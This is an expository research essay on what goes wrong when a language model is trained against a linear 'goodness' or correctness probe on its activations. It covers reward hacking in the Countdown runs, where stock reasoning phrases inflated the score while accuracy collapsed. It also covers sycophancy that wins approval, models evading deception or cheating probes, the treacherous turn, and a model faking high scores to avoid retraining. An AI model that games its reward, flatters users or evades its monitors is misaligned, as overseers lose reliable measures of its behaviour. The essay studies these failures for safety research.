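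*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the fall geometrically. It represents each way of behaving as a point that records how often an agent takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and both the proxy and the true reward are linear on it. Training moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too, until the point hits a face and has to slide along it.

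Suppose behaviour has two features: helpfulness x, which can't exceed 1, and flattery y, which can't exceed 5. The proxy is x + y and the true reward is x − 0.2y. Training first raises both features equally, to (1, 1), where the true reward is 0.8. After that only flattery can grow, and at (1, 5) the true reward is back to zero. So the proxy can fail badly even when the relationship between features and goodness is linear everywhere, because helpfulness can reach its limit while flattery keeps growing.

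The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs in small simulated environments such as grid worlds. This was less likely when the angle between the true and proxy rewards was small.

### Limits on pressure

Limiting the pressure helps at both links, and a developer can do it without knowing which one would fail. It repairs neither.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for early stopping. The developer sets an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and training stops once the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. In the flattery example, the rate is √2 on the way to (1, 1) and 1 afterwards, which is 71% of the maximum, or sin 45°. Training therefore stops at (1, 1) if θ is above 45 degrees. The actual angle is 56 degrees, so training should stop there.

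The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it is pessimistic and lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the bound on the angle is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Applying the rule to a language model would also require estimating how often the model takes every action in every situation, which is impractical.

In a cruder version, the developer has people rate samples as the pressure increases and stops when the ratings stop rising. This loses little if the curve bends gradually. On the curve G = P − 0.1P², for example, stopping at P = 4 gives G = 2.4, which is 96% of the peak. In a change of regime, the ratings don't level off before they fall, so the developer should have a sample rated at each new level of pressure before using any outputs from it.

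A KL penalty is easier to apply. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and didn't improve the score at any given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also warn against comparing methods by divergence, because a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot. Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence limit that grows with the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. If we assume, very roughly, that labelled examples count like comparisons, the limit for a probe fitted to 500 of them would be about 6.2, which best-of-n reaches at around 1,360 candidates. If only a tenth of the examples bear on the request, the limit is lower and best-of-n reaches it at about 135.

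*Goodhart Taxonomy* also recommends quantilization, which means choosing at random from a top fraction of the candidates instead of taking the highest. In the earlier example, where one text in 10,000 is bad but outscores every good one, the highest-scoring of 100,000 candidates is almost certainly bad. A random choice from the top 1% is bad only about 1% of the time, since those 1,000 texts include about ten bad ones. The drawback is a lower score, on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean instead of 4.4 if scores follow a bell curve.

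Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that such a limit is unavoidable for any fixed objective that judges outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable optimizer does worse than one that acts without any knowledge of the world, unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. The designer must convey enough information to identify many safe outcomes, because most will turn out to be unattainable. They also prove that, however little information the designer conveys, some objective combined with the right amount of optimization pressure improves on the starting point, a result they call Goldilocks' law.

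The proof of catastrophe assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others, or at least of those outside its cluster. A concept of goodness learned from human writing should generalize much further, for example from one kind of cruelty to another. Goldilocks' law shows only that a suitable objective exists, and a particular goodness probe may not be one.

A developer can also extend the fitted range by labelling high-scoring texts and refitting the probe. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds βd log k to the final gold score but doesn't reduce the loss from regression. The new labels may not help a linear probe, however. If texts on the curve G = P − 0.1P² are spread evenly between scores of 0 and 10, the best straight line through them is flat, so the developer would need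 a richer probe or another feature that separates the good texts from the bad. And if people reject the high-scoring texts but the model doesn't, refitting on the new labels makes the score a better guide to goodness but widens the probe gap.

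## Causal failures: raising the score without raising what it measures

A causal failure, unlike a regressional or extremal one, requires an intervention. Someone changes one of the causes of a high score, and the change breaks the connection that made the score informative. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this can happen even if the optimizer understood the original relationship perfectly. A company may know exactly how wind speed varies across a plain and still spoil its forecasts by covering the plain with windmills, which alter the wind.

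### Where the optimizer can intervene

Human approval is a useful example because it resembles goodness and often stands in for it. Suppose a developer fits a probe to replies that people have marked as good or bad. People can only judge how good a reply seems, so the causes run roughly like this:

goodness → seeming good → approval → high score

The last arrow holds only if the model's activations carry an estimate of how people will react and the probe has learned to read it. For ordinary replies, all four are correlated, and the probe does well on a test set. Under optimization, the result depends on which part of the chain changes.

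Training might teach the model a calm, authoritative tone that makes its replies seem better. Approval then rises while goodness stays the same. This is an intermediary intervention, since it acts between the goal and the proxy. If every reply ends up seeming equally good, approval carries no information about goodness.

Steering sets the probe's score directly, bypassing the causal chain that normally produces it. This is metric manipulation, which Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate with a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything.

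Goodness and approval can also have a shared cause. Suppose careful thought makes replies better and, separately, makes them read well. Let care have variance 1, and let goodness and approval each equal care plus an independent error with variance 0.25. Their correlation is 0.8. Training then brings every reply up to the same high level of care. The replies get better on average, but only the independent errors still vary, so the correlation falls to zero. Picking the most approved reply now gives, on average, no better a reply than picking at random. In Manheim and Garrabrant's version, a teacher trains general test-taking skills, and the scores on two different tests become less correlated.

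Manheim and Garrabrant would call flattery an ignored additional cause, because it raises approval without affecting goodness. Suppose approval is the sum of goodness and flattery, which are independent and have variance 1. A reply chosen for having approval 2 units above average is, on average, 1 unit better than a typical reply. If training instead adds 2 units of flattery to every reply, approval rises by the same 2 units but goodness doesn't change. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore count an ignored cause as regressional or extremal when somebody only selects among existing replies, and as causal when somebody changes the amount of flattery. They call one version the cobra effect, after a story about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people began to breed them.

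Reinforcement learning combines selection with intervention. Each step favours some of the replies the model has just written, and the flattering ones may really be slightly better on average. The weight update then makes flattery more common in all replies, including those that are no better than before.

### Approval as a confound

People sometimes approve of things that are bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving somebody. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, flattering replies made participants less willing to act considerately towards others. Yet they rated these replies higher in quality and trusted the flattering model more. A probe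 fitted to their ratings would have learned to reward the more harmful advice.

The evidence that training exploits this is weaker. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards designed to imitate human ratings, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether answers were correct. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely improved. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll identify major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

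An approval failure can occur at either link. The error is a probe gap if the model distinguishes being good from being liked and the probe tracks being liked. It is a concept gap if the model's own concept of goodness is little more than a prediction of what people will praise, because a reply that seems good then raises the model's evaluation along with the score. Models can at least represent similar things separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a direction for what people of a past era believed is nearly at right angles to a direction for truth.

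Even if the model makes the distinction, the data used to fit the probe may not include cases that show it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which a language model knows a secret bit (0 or 1) and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. For a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to lie to rivals, this probe's AUROC for truth in rival conversations was 0.006, meaning it ranked almost everything backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

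The second probe had about twice as many examples, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Aliasing also doesn't determine what a probe will read. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probes fitted on allies still tracked the truth fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

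Approval and goodness rarely match perfectly in a set of labelled replies, but they may match often enough that we can't tell which one a probe detects. The remedy is to include replies where they differ, such as sound advice that the user will hate, or warm encouragement to read a partner's private messages. The labels have to come from careful judgment, because quick ratings would just record approval again. If approval and goodness disagree on every reply in a test set, the AUROCs for the two add up to 1, so a probe that scores 0.2 for goodness scores 0.8 for approval.

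### Heating the thermometer

A thermometer in a cold room may be accurate to a tenth of a degree. If you hold a candle under it, the reading rises to 40 °C and the room stays cold. The thermometer still measures the temperature of its bulb correctly, but that temperature is a good guide to the room's only while the room is what warms the bulb.

Steering raises a probe's score without raising the goodness it is supposed to measure. The score rises by the same amount whether the probe's AUROC was 0.6 or 1.0, because AUROC only measures how well the probe separates activations that the model produced by reading texts. A more accurate probe therefore doesn't prevent this failure, though it would reduce a regressional one.

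Passing gradients through the probe can make such a change permanent. The easiest way for training to raise all scores by 5 may be to add a constant vector along w to the layer's output. All texts would keep their rank and the AUROC wouldn't change, so a developer who monitored only the AUROC wouldn't notice. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a fixed probe stopped flagging harmful replies because their activations had moved across its threshold, although harmful and harmless replies remained separable.

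A thermometer can also affect the room it measures. If it controls the heating, warming its bulb with the candle will switch the heating off and the room will get colder. Later layers of a language model may likewise use the probe's direction, in which case steering along it can change the model's verdict on an act. Suppose steering leads a model to call a theft acceptable. The model's evaluation C has then risen with the score P, so the probe gap may be small, but the theft is as bad as it was. If the model uses the probe's direction, the failure therefore moves from the probe link to the concept link.

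### Predicting a property and using it

A probe may be able to read a direction that the model doesn't use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that researchers train the probe after the model and on a different task, so the probe's accuracy measures the information in the activations but not what later layers do with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, still gives the same warning. Models also pick up information they don't need. In an artificial task in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes could decode a property from the trained model considerably better than chance, even though the property occurred at random and was useless for the task.

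Estimating how good an act is helps a language model predict the next word, because texts about kind acts tend to continue with thanks and praise, and texts about cruel ones with blame. A goodness probe could read this estimate almost perfectly even if the estimate had no effect on the model's own actions. Training the model to raise the probe's score would then make the acts it writes about sound better, but might not improve its own actions.

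Researchers can test for use by removing a property and seeing what changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a method that fits a linear probe, removes its direction from the activations, and repeats the process until linear probes can no longer find the property. If w has length one, each removal replaces h with

h − (w·h)w

In the earlier example with w = (0.8, 0.6), removing the component along w changes the activation (3, 1) to (0.6, −0.8), for which w·h is zero. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists what a removal test must show. The model must contain the property, and its performance must fall after the property is removed, by more than it falls after removing an equal amount of random information. Adding the property back should restore most of the performance.

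Belinkov describes studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether models use the information that probes detect. One team used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects, so it apparently used that information. The amnesic experiments showed that removing a property that probes detect easily doesn't always hurt a model's performance much.

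Steering along a direction and removing it can also give conflicting evidence about what the direction does. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually got right but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe identified these failures with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. None of the 29 ways of steering that Liu tried corrected them. Yet erasing the signal lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while random erasures made almost no difference. Liu attributes this to the direction overlapping heavily with ones the model needs to answer questions. Damage after removal therefore shows that the model uses something along that direction, but this may not be the property the researcher had in mind. For example, removing a goodness direction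 might mainly damage a model's understanding of what people want.

Some directions can be read but not used to steer a model, and the reverse also happens. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes a direction that reliably changed which language a model wrote in, but removing it didn't fully erase the language, presumably because the model also represented it elsewhere. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), adding a vector made a Llama model do a simple first-letter task with 96% accuracy, although a standard method for reading the answer from the activations succeeded less than 5% of the time.

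To test a goodness probe, a developer would therefore want to try both steering with the probe's direction and removing it, and compare the effects on the model's verdicts and choices with those of doing the same with a random direction.

### A correctness probe as a reward

The clearest experiment concerns arithmetic, because no program can check whether a reply is good. For a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on Countdown. In this task, the model must combine three or four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. After 100 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, with a short program checking the answers, the model solved 53.5% of problems on the first attempt, up from 28.6%.

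They then fitted a logistic regression to the activations at layer 16, at the token where the model stops reasoning and is about to answer. On 406 new problems, the probe distinguished correct attempts from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised accuracy by 12.1 points, from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the model answered only the half of the problems on which the probe was most confident, it got 98% of them right. The probe did nearly as well in a model three times the size, with an AUROC of 0.974 and a gain of 8.6 points from choosing among 16 attempts.

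Next, they used the probe's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct as the reward, instead of the program. Run A continued from the model they had fitted the probe on. Run B started from the earlier model, which had not yet had any reinforcement learning.

| Step | Run A: score | Run A: accuracy | Run B: score | Run B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
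| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

Run A seemed to be training well for about 30 steps, then its accuracy collapsed as its score climbed to 0.99. Run B began failing immediately, and by step 20 its score had nearly doubled while its accuracy had fallen by a third. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that both models had almost mastered the task.

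Yeung and Ramaswamy traced the failure to stock phrases of careful reasoning. They counted how many of seven markers each attempt contained, including "let me", "step by step", numbered steps and verification words. In the model trained on real correctness, 15% of attempts had at least three markers, and the number of markers correlated with correctness at 0.32. At the end of run B, every attempt had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. In one attempt, the model had to reach 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68. It used the stock phrases but answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

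On ordinary attempts, the probe must have used much better information about correctness than these phrases alone. If the number of markers followed a bell curve among both correct and incorrect attempts, a correlation of 0.32 would give an AUROC of about 0.69, far below 0.98. But the phrases apparently also helped raise the score, and a model this small can learn to write "step by step" far more easily than it can learn arithmetic. Run A reached the same score by learning to ramble and give many answers in one attempt, while run B settled on a single answer early.

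This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The figures on phrases compare run B with the model trained on real correctness, which was not run B's starting point, so they don't show how much the phrases spread during the run. They also don't show how much the phrases contributed to the high scores. A direct test would be to insert the phrases into wrong attempts without changing the arithmetic and measure how much the scores rise. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest that the probe picked up the phrases because its fitting data contained no deliberate contrast between correct answers in plain prose and wrong answers in polished prose. They propose rewriting all attempts in the same neutral style before fitting, but have not tried it.

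### Steering before and after

They also tested whether the probe's direction influenced the model. In 97 attempts, they added a vector along that direction at the end of the reasoning, let the model finish, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy when they added a random vector of the same length. At strength 1, the vector was as long as an average activation.

| Strength | Before: probe direction minus random | After run A: probe direction minus random |
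|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7.2 points | +4.1 points |
| 1 | +2.1 points | +8.3 points |
| 2 | −3.1 points | −5.2 points |

Before the reward training, the probe predicted correctness very well, but steering along its direction had no clear effect. After training, steering made a difference of 8.3 points, which Yeung and Ramaswamy interpret as a sign that training had made the direction partly causal. Steering the same model at the same strength along a different direction, which also predicted correctness but had not been optimized, made a difference of only −1.5 points.

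The 8.3-point difference is weak evidence. It is the largest of three results, and its standard error is about 6 points if each of the 97 attempts counts as an independent trial. Most of the difference comes from the random vector lowering accuracy from 23.7% to 17.0%, since the probe's direction raised it only to 25.3%. In the test of the unoptimized direction, random vectors of the same strength left the same model at 25.8%. The random baseline therefore varied by 8.8 points between the two tests, more than the 8.3-point difference between the probe's direction and the random vector.

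The failure of the reward itself is much larger and doesn't depend on the steering result, but it was observed only in two training runs of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, on one arithmetic task with one training algorithm. Yeung and Ramaswamy didn't repeat the reward runs on the larger model. That model almost never gave several answers in one attempt, so at least run A's way of getting a high score might not work there.

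### Which kinds of failure the project mixes

The spread of stock phrases is mainly a causal failure. In the original model, the phrases tended to appear when the reasoning had gone well. After training, they appeared because the reward favoured them, so they were no longer evidence about the arithmetic. The phrases are an ignored additional cause of the score, which does little harm when the probe only selects among attempts but a lot once training can change it. This fits the finding that choosing among 16 attempts worked well while training on the score did not.

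But part of the fall in correlation may come from the narrower range of marker counts, as it does among top-scoring texts under ordinary regression. The counts still varied above three, so the narrower range probably isn't the whole explanation.

The runs also have an extremal component. The probe's training data contained few attempts full of stock phrases, and none from a model trained for 60 steps to maximize the probe's score. Run B was outside the fitted range from the start, when its average score was 0.47 but only 30% of its attempts were correct. To separate the causal and extremal effects, one could draw thousands of attempts per problem from the original model and keep the highest-scoring one. This procedure doesn't change the model, so if accuracy fell there too, extreme scores alone would be enough to cause the failure. If accuracy kept rising, the more likely cause would be the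 change that training made to the model.

Metric manipulation may also have contributed. In each round, the project scored text using a copy of the model reloaded from the latest checkpoint. Changes in the trained model's activations could therefore influence later rewards, unlike in Prasad and colleagues' method, where the copy never changed. A small part of the rise from 0.45 to 0.99 might be a shift along the probe's direction that would have occurred for any text. Scoring the final attempts on the original model would show how much.

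The project provides less evidence about the split between probe and concept. The answer-checking program serves as G, so P − G is known exactly, but nobody measured C after the collapse. If a probe refitted to the final model could still pick out the wrong equations, the model would have kept its knowledge of correctness, and the old probe would have stopped detecting it. If no probe could, the training might have damaged that knowledge.

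Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried safer ways of using the probe in training. When they multiplied the probe's score by the program's verdict, a wrong answer could earn at most a tenth of the full reward, and accuracy didn't collapse. In another run, the probe selected four of every eight attempts for the model to learn from, while the program still set the reward. Accuracy held up again, but the model's style changed and it gave half as many answers per attempt. Both methods rely on the program's verdicts, so neither would work for a goodness probe.

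### Drift without anyone trying to fool the probe

A probe can also go out of date when the model is trained for reasons unrelated to the probe. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's output, but many different sets of weights produce the same output, so nothing in ordinary training keeps the model's activations aligned with the probe's direction. Suppose training rotated every activation in the two-number example by 90 degrees and changed the next layer's weights to compensate. The model would behave exactly as before, but (3, 1) would become (−1, 3), and with w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = −1 its score would drop from 2 to 0.

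Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version that others had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In each version, a single direction perfectly separated reasoning questions from factual ones, but the two directions had an average cosine of only 0.45, an angle of 63 degrees. The direction had changed even though the training didn't reward or penalize either the direction or the distinction.

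In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), probes fitted to a model fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 further training steps, but the information was still there. Dingeto ran the same texts through the model before and after the extra training and, without using labels, fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) from one set of activations to the other. The map restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone accounted for about half of the change.

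How much a probe degrades depends on the kind of training and on the layer. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples shifted and compressed several directions for alignment-related concepts, whereas reinforcement learning with checkable rewards largely preserved them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that a direction for refusing harmful requests, taken from a model before it was trained as an assistant, had only limited effect afterwards. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked features in a fixed dictionary and found that about 28% of the active set had changed by the end of training. The largest shifts at layer 27 were more than four times as large as those at layers 6 and 13, so a probe in an earlier layer may stay accurate for longer.

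Apparent drift can also come from the way it is measured. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), probes fitted under one prompt scored between 0.77 and 0.83 there but between 0.16 and 0.73 after researchers adapted the prompt, even though the weights hadn't changed. Padding of the same length lowered scores similarly. Refitting the probe in each condition can also make prompts appear to have a larger effect than they do. Jayabahu gave one unchanged model 14 system prompts and fitted a new probe under each. The new probes' AUROC for truth in rival conversations ranged from 0.08 to 1.00, while that of a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.00.

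A developer who trains a model on a goodness score needs to know how much of any later failure is drift of this kind. One control is to train a second copy for the same number of steps on a reward that doesn't involve the probe, then compare how well the original probe works on both copies, using identical texts and prompts. If the probe has deteriorated equally on both, drift alone could explain the loss. Drift alone should also raise scores about as often as it lowers them, whereas training on the score keeps the changes that raise it.

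An affine map like Dingeto's can update the old probe, and a frozen copy of the model keeps drift out of the reward. Neither would have prevented the stock phrases in the Countdown runs, because the phrases were in the text itself and the frozen copy would have processed them too.

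## Adversarial failures: when the optimized model works against the probe

An adversarial failure requires an agent that knows there is a probe and wants something from it. The stock phrases in the Countdown runs spread because they raised the score, which didn't require such an agent.

### Agents that exploit a metric

*Goodhart Taxonomy* defines adversarial Goodhart by the incentive that optimizing a proxy creates for anyone with a different goal, who gains by making whatever serves that goal score well on the proxy. The post assumes that the two goals compete for the same resources, so the other agent's gain is your loss. Its main AI example is the treacherous turn, in which an AI does what people want only until it is strong enough to take over. Developers want good behaviour forever but can only select for it during training, so an AI with other plans has a reason to behave well during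 training.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failures into two families by the source of the agent's motive. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has its own goal, knows which metric someone else will select on, and acts beforehand to exploit that selection. This resembles Campbell's law, which holds that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people corrupt it. In a cobra effect, whoever chose the metric also creates the motive by rewarding the agent for high values, which adds the metric to the agent's existing goal. Agents in either family can also cause regressional, extremal or causal failures, for example by changing an ignored cause of the score or by pushing the score to extremes.

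Their model of the first family is short:

regulator's metric = regulator's goal + X

agent's metric = agent's goal × X

Suppose a probe's score is the sum of a text's goodness and its polish, and a company wants the probe to select texts that favour its product. The company publishes only texts that are more polished than average and praise the product, or less polished than average and criticize it. If goodness, polish and favour (how strongly a text supports the product) were independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 before this filtering, the published texts are neutral on average, so a check for overall bias finds nothing. The developer introduces the bias by selecting texts with high scores. A text that scores 3 has a 98% chance of being more polished than average, so its expected favour is 0.77. Its expected goodness is still 1.5, as ordinary regression predicts,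 so quality ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either unless the raters minded the slant.

### Whether training counts as an agent

Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights only to reduce the loss that the developer wrote down. It would be odd to call it an adversary, although people often describe its results as adversarial. Whether the definition of adversarial Goodhart fits depends on how the developer uses the probe in training.

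If gradients pass through the probe, the developer's optimizer changes the score directly, which is metric manipulation, a causal failure. The outcome can look like deception because the score no longer reflects the model's evaluation, but this can happen without any agent intending it.

Using the score only as a reward resembles a cobra effect, and is one if the trained model has goals and a high score becomes one of them. If the model has only become more likely to write certain texts, the regressional, extremal and causal kinds describe the failure just as well. A small model that writes "step by step" more often is probably an example of this second case.

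The definition clearly fits a model that knows about the probe and has a reason to fake a high score, such as expecting developers to retrain it if it scores low. This can happen even if developers only use the probe for monitoring and never train on it.

The distinction affects which defences work. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the proxy secret, as a company might not tell employees how it evaluates them. Secrecy could help against a model that would otherwise plan around the probe, though Garrabrant doubts that it would work against a superintelligent one. It doesn't help if the failure comes from gradients or rewards, since these change the weights whether or not the model knows that the probe exists. The post also suggests choosing a proxy so simple, and optimizing it so hard, that adversaries have no room to influence the result. Doing this with a goodness probe would invite extremal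 failures. Garrabrant doesn't recommend the approach either and offers it only as "all I have".

Critics reasonably object that the adversarial category is too broad, since it covers a lying model, a scheming company and, in loose usage, gradient-based optimization.

### The dispute over training on probes

The case against training on probes is that the model may learn to evade them. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a 2022 argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Wehner and Fritz point out that models trained against detectors have sometimes come to evade them while keeping the unwanted behaviour.

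Byrnes calls the argument "100% right" for straightforward training of language models, unless interpretability tools someday become good enough to detect every bad thought. The exception is the brain-like design, in which a reward doesn't directly rewrite the beliefs that trigger it. Byrnes's example is compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, but wanting the friend to be well doesn't directly change that belief.

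Byrnes weakened this claim in a footnote added on 13 February 2026. Suppose a deception probe feeds into the reward, and the system already has two deceptive plans, only one of which the probe detects. The reward won't create the undetected plan, but if the system happens to carry it out, the reward makes the system more likely to do so again. Intermediate plans may also earn part of the reward, which would let training reach the undetected plan in steps. Byrnes still thinks this design is much less obviously doomed than training a language model on a probe, because the reward can't directly alter the learned structure of beliefs.

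Language models don't separate beliefs from desires, but one can still ask which quantity the training changes. Let π(y) be the probability that a model writes reply y, and P(y) the probe's score for that reply. The average score is

J = Σ π(y) × P(y)

where the sum covers all possible replies. Take a model that writes one of two replies with equal probability, and suppose they score 2 and 1. J is 1.5. Training can raise it to 1.9 by making the model write the better-scoring reply 90% of the time. It can also raise it to 1.9 by leaving the replies as they are and changing the activations so that each scores 0.4 more. Ordinary reinforcement learning computes only the first kind of change. It weights the gradient of log π(y) by the score and treats the score as a fixed number. Passing gradients through the probe supplies the second kind, the gradient of P(y).

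Charlie Steiner uses this difference to argue that training on the reward alone does not teach a model to fool its probe, whereas following the probe's gradient does. Steiner accepts that the reward can still lead a model into situations that satisfy the probe improperly, and compares this to people reading gossip magazines to satisfy an instinct for keeping up with their own tribe. This fairly describes the Countdown runs, where the score served only as a reward and accuracy still collapsed. Steiner's claim is therefore about how the activations change for a given text, and does not imply that high-scoring texts will be good.

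*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a forum post from March 2026, compares two ways of training against a probe. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a task, and an accurate probe flags 16 of them as cheating. Nearly all of the other 16 passed because the model didn't cheat, and very few because something inside it made the probe fail, so reinforcing them mostly reinforces not cheating. If the probe's output is instead part of the loss and gradients flow through it, the easiest change is a small rotation of one representation, and the cheating can continue. The post agrees with Yudkowsky that both methods put some pressure on interpretability, but argues that the ratio of benefit to damage can differ enormously between them.

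Suppose half of a model's replies are bad, the probe misses 1% of those, and training removes every reply it catches. About 99% of the remaining replies are good. But the probe now misses every bad reply that remains, even though it gives each text the same score as before. If only 1% of the original replies were good, about half of the remaining ones are bad. The argument is therefore strongest where the model can already behave well easily. A model can usually admit that it doesn't know a fact, but the small Countdown model couldn't do the arithmetic reliably, and picking up phrases was easier.

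Critics answer that reinforcement learning is useful because it finds behaviour that a model almost never shows at first. A kind of reply that starts at one in 10,000 would grow to about half of all replies in about 13 rounds if each round doubled its odds. With a detector that only raises an alarm, a missed bad reply earns the same reward as a good one, so training doesn't reinforce it more than good replies. A goodness probe gives graded scores, so if a bad reply scores 9 and a good one 6, training reinforces the bad one more, and it can displace good replies. The argument about rates is therefore noticeably weaker for goodness probes than for the cheating detectors it was written about.

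In a comment, the post's author ranks four designs from worst to best, which are passing gradients through the probe, using its score as a reward, computing that reward on a frozen copy, and separating beliefs from values as Byrnes proposes. The author expects the last to be hard to achieve in language models. A commenter under Byrnes's post suggests applying the reward's updates only to the parameters responsible for desires, but adds that such parameters may not exist. The ranking's author also concedes that the argument about rates probably fails against a superintelligence that reasons about how to subvert the probe. Subverting it would still be difficult, like beating a brain scanner that recognizes your lies 99.9% of the time.

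Even when a probe is left out of training, using it to choose between models can still favor those that evade it. Another commenter imagines a company that never trains on its detector but discards any model the detector catches and starts again. Suppose 60% of new models are aligned, 30% are misaligned and detectable, and 10% are misaligned and undetectable. The company keeps only models from the first and last groups, so it ends up with an undetectably misaligned model about 14% of the time (0.1/0.7). This 14% is the fair baseline for judging training on a probe, rather than the rate when nobody selects on the detector.

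### Toxicity probes before and after training

Researchers can check for evasion by comparing three kinds of probe after training: the one used in training, held-out probes fitted beforehand on other examples, and retrained probes fitted from scratch to the new model's activations. If only the probe used in training deteriorates, the change is specific to that probe. If the held-out probes also fail but the retrained ones work, the information is still there in a form that the old probes can't detect. If the retrained probes fail too, a linear probe can no longer detect the information.

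Wehner and Fritz made this comparison for their toxicity probes. They ran their preference training on 10,000 prompts, ranking the replies once with one probe, once with the average of ten probes and, as a baseline, with an ordinary text classifier. Before training, 23% of the model's replies to toxic comments were toxic.

| Who ranked the replies | Toxic replies | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
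|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Training on the probes made the model less toxic, and all the probes could still detect toxicity afterward. Oddly, the run that used no probe weakened probe detection the most. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on probe scores encourages the model to preserve the features that the probes detect. But preference training uses only the text in all three runs. When a probe is used, its scores only determine which reply is preferred, so the model gets no more information about the probe's direction than about the classifier's internals.

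The probes may instead have scored worse only because the test became harder. The researchers used the same text classifier to rank replies for training and to label them as toxic or not when testing the probes. Training on its rankings would have removed the replies it rated most toxic and left borderline ones, which are harder for any probe to classify. Testing every probe on one fixed set of texts, processed by each trained model in turn, would distinguish between these explanations.

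The differences may also be noise. Wehner and Fritz ran each version with a single random seed and warn that the results are noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the probe-trained models produced only three or four more toxic replies than the classifier-trained one. If the AUROCs come from the same 100 replies, the classifier-trained model's AUROC of 0.87 is based on 11 toxic examples and has a standard error of about 0.07, which is as large as the difference between its AUROC and that of the single-probe run.

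Wehner and Fritz's second experiment, which passed gradients through the probe to penalize toxic activations, hints at the expected damage. The AUROC of the probe used in training was 0.94 with the penalty and 0.97 without it, compared with 0.95 and 0.96 for held-out probes and 0.97 and 0.96 for retrained probes. Evading one particular probe would produce this pattern, though the differences here are very small. Wehner and Fritz believe training lowered the scores of toxic and harmless replies alike, so moving the threshold would restore most of the accuracy. But a uniform shift can't explain the drop in AUROC, because it doesn't change how the replies are ranked.

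In tests with ten probes and three ways of combining them, raising the weight of the penalty from 1 to 1,000 did not clearly improve behaviour. The share of toxic replies stayed between 32% and 42%, compared with 40% without a penalty.

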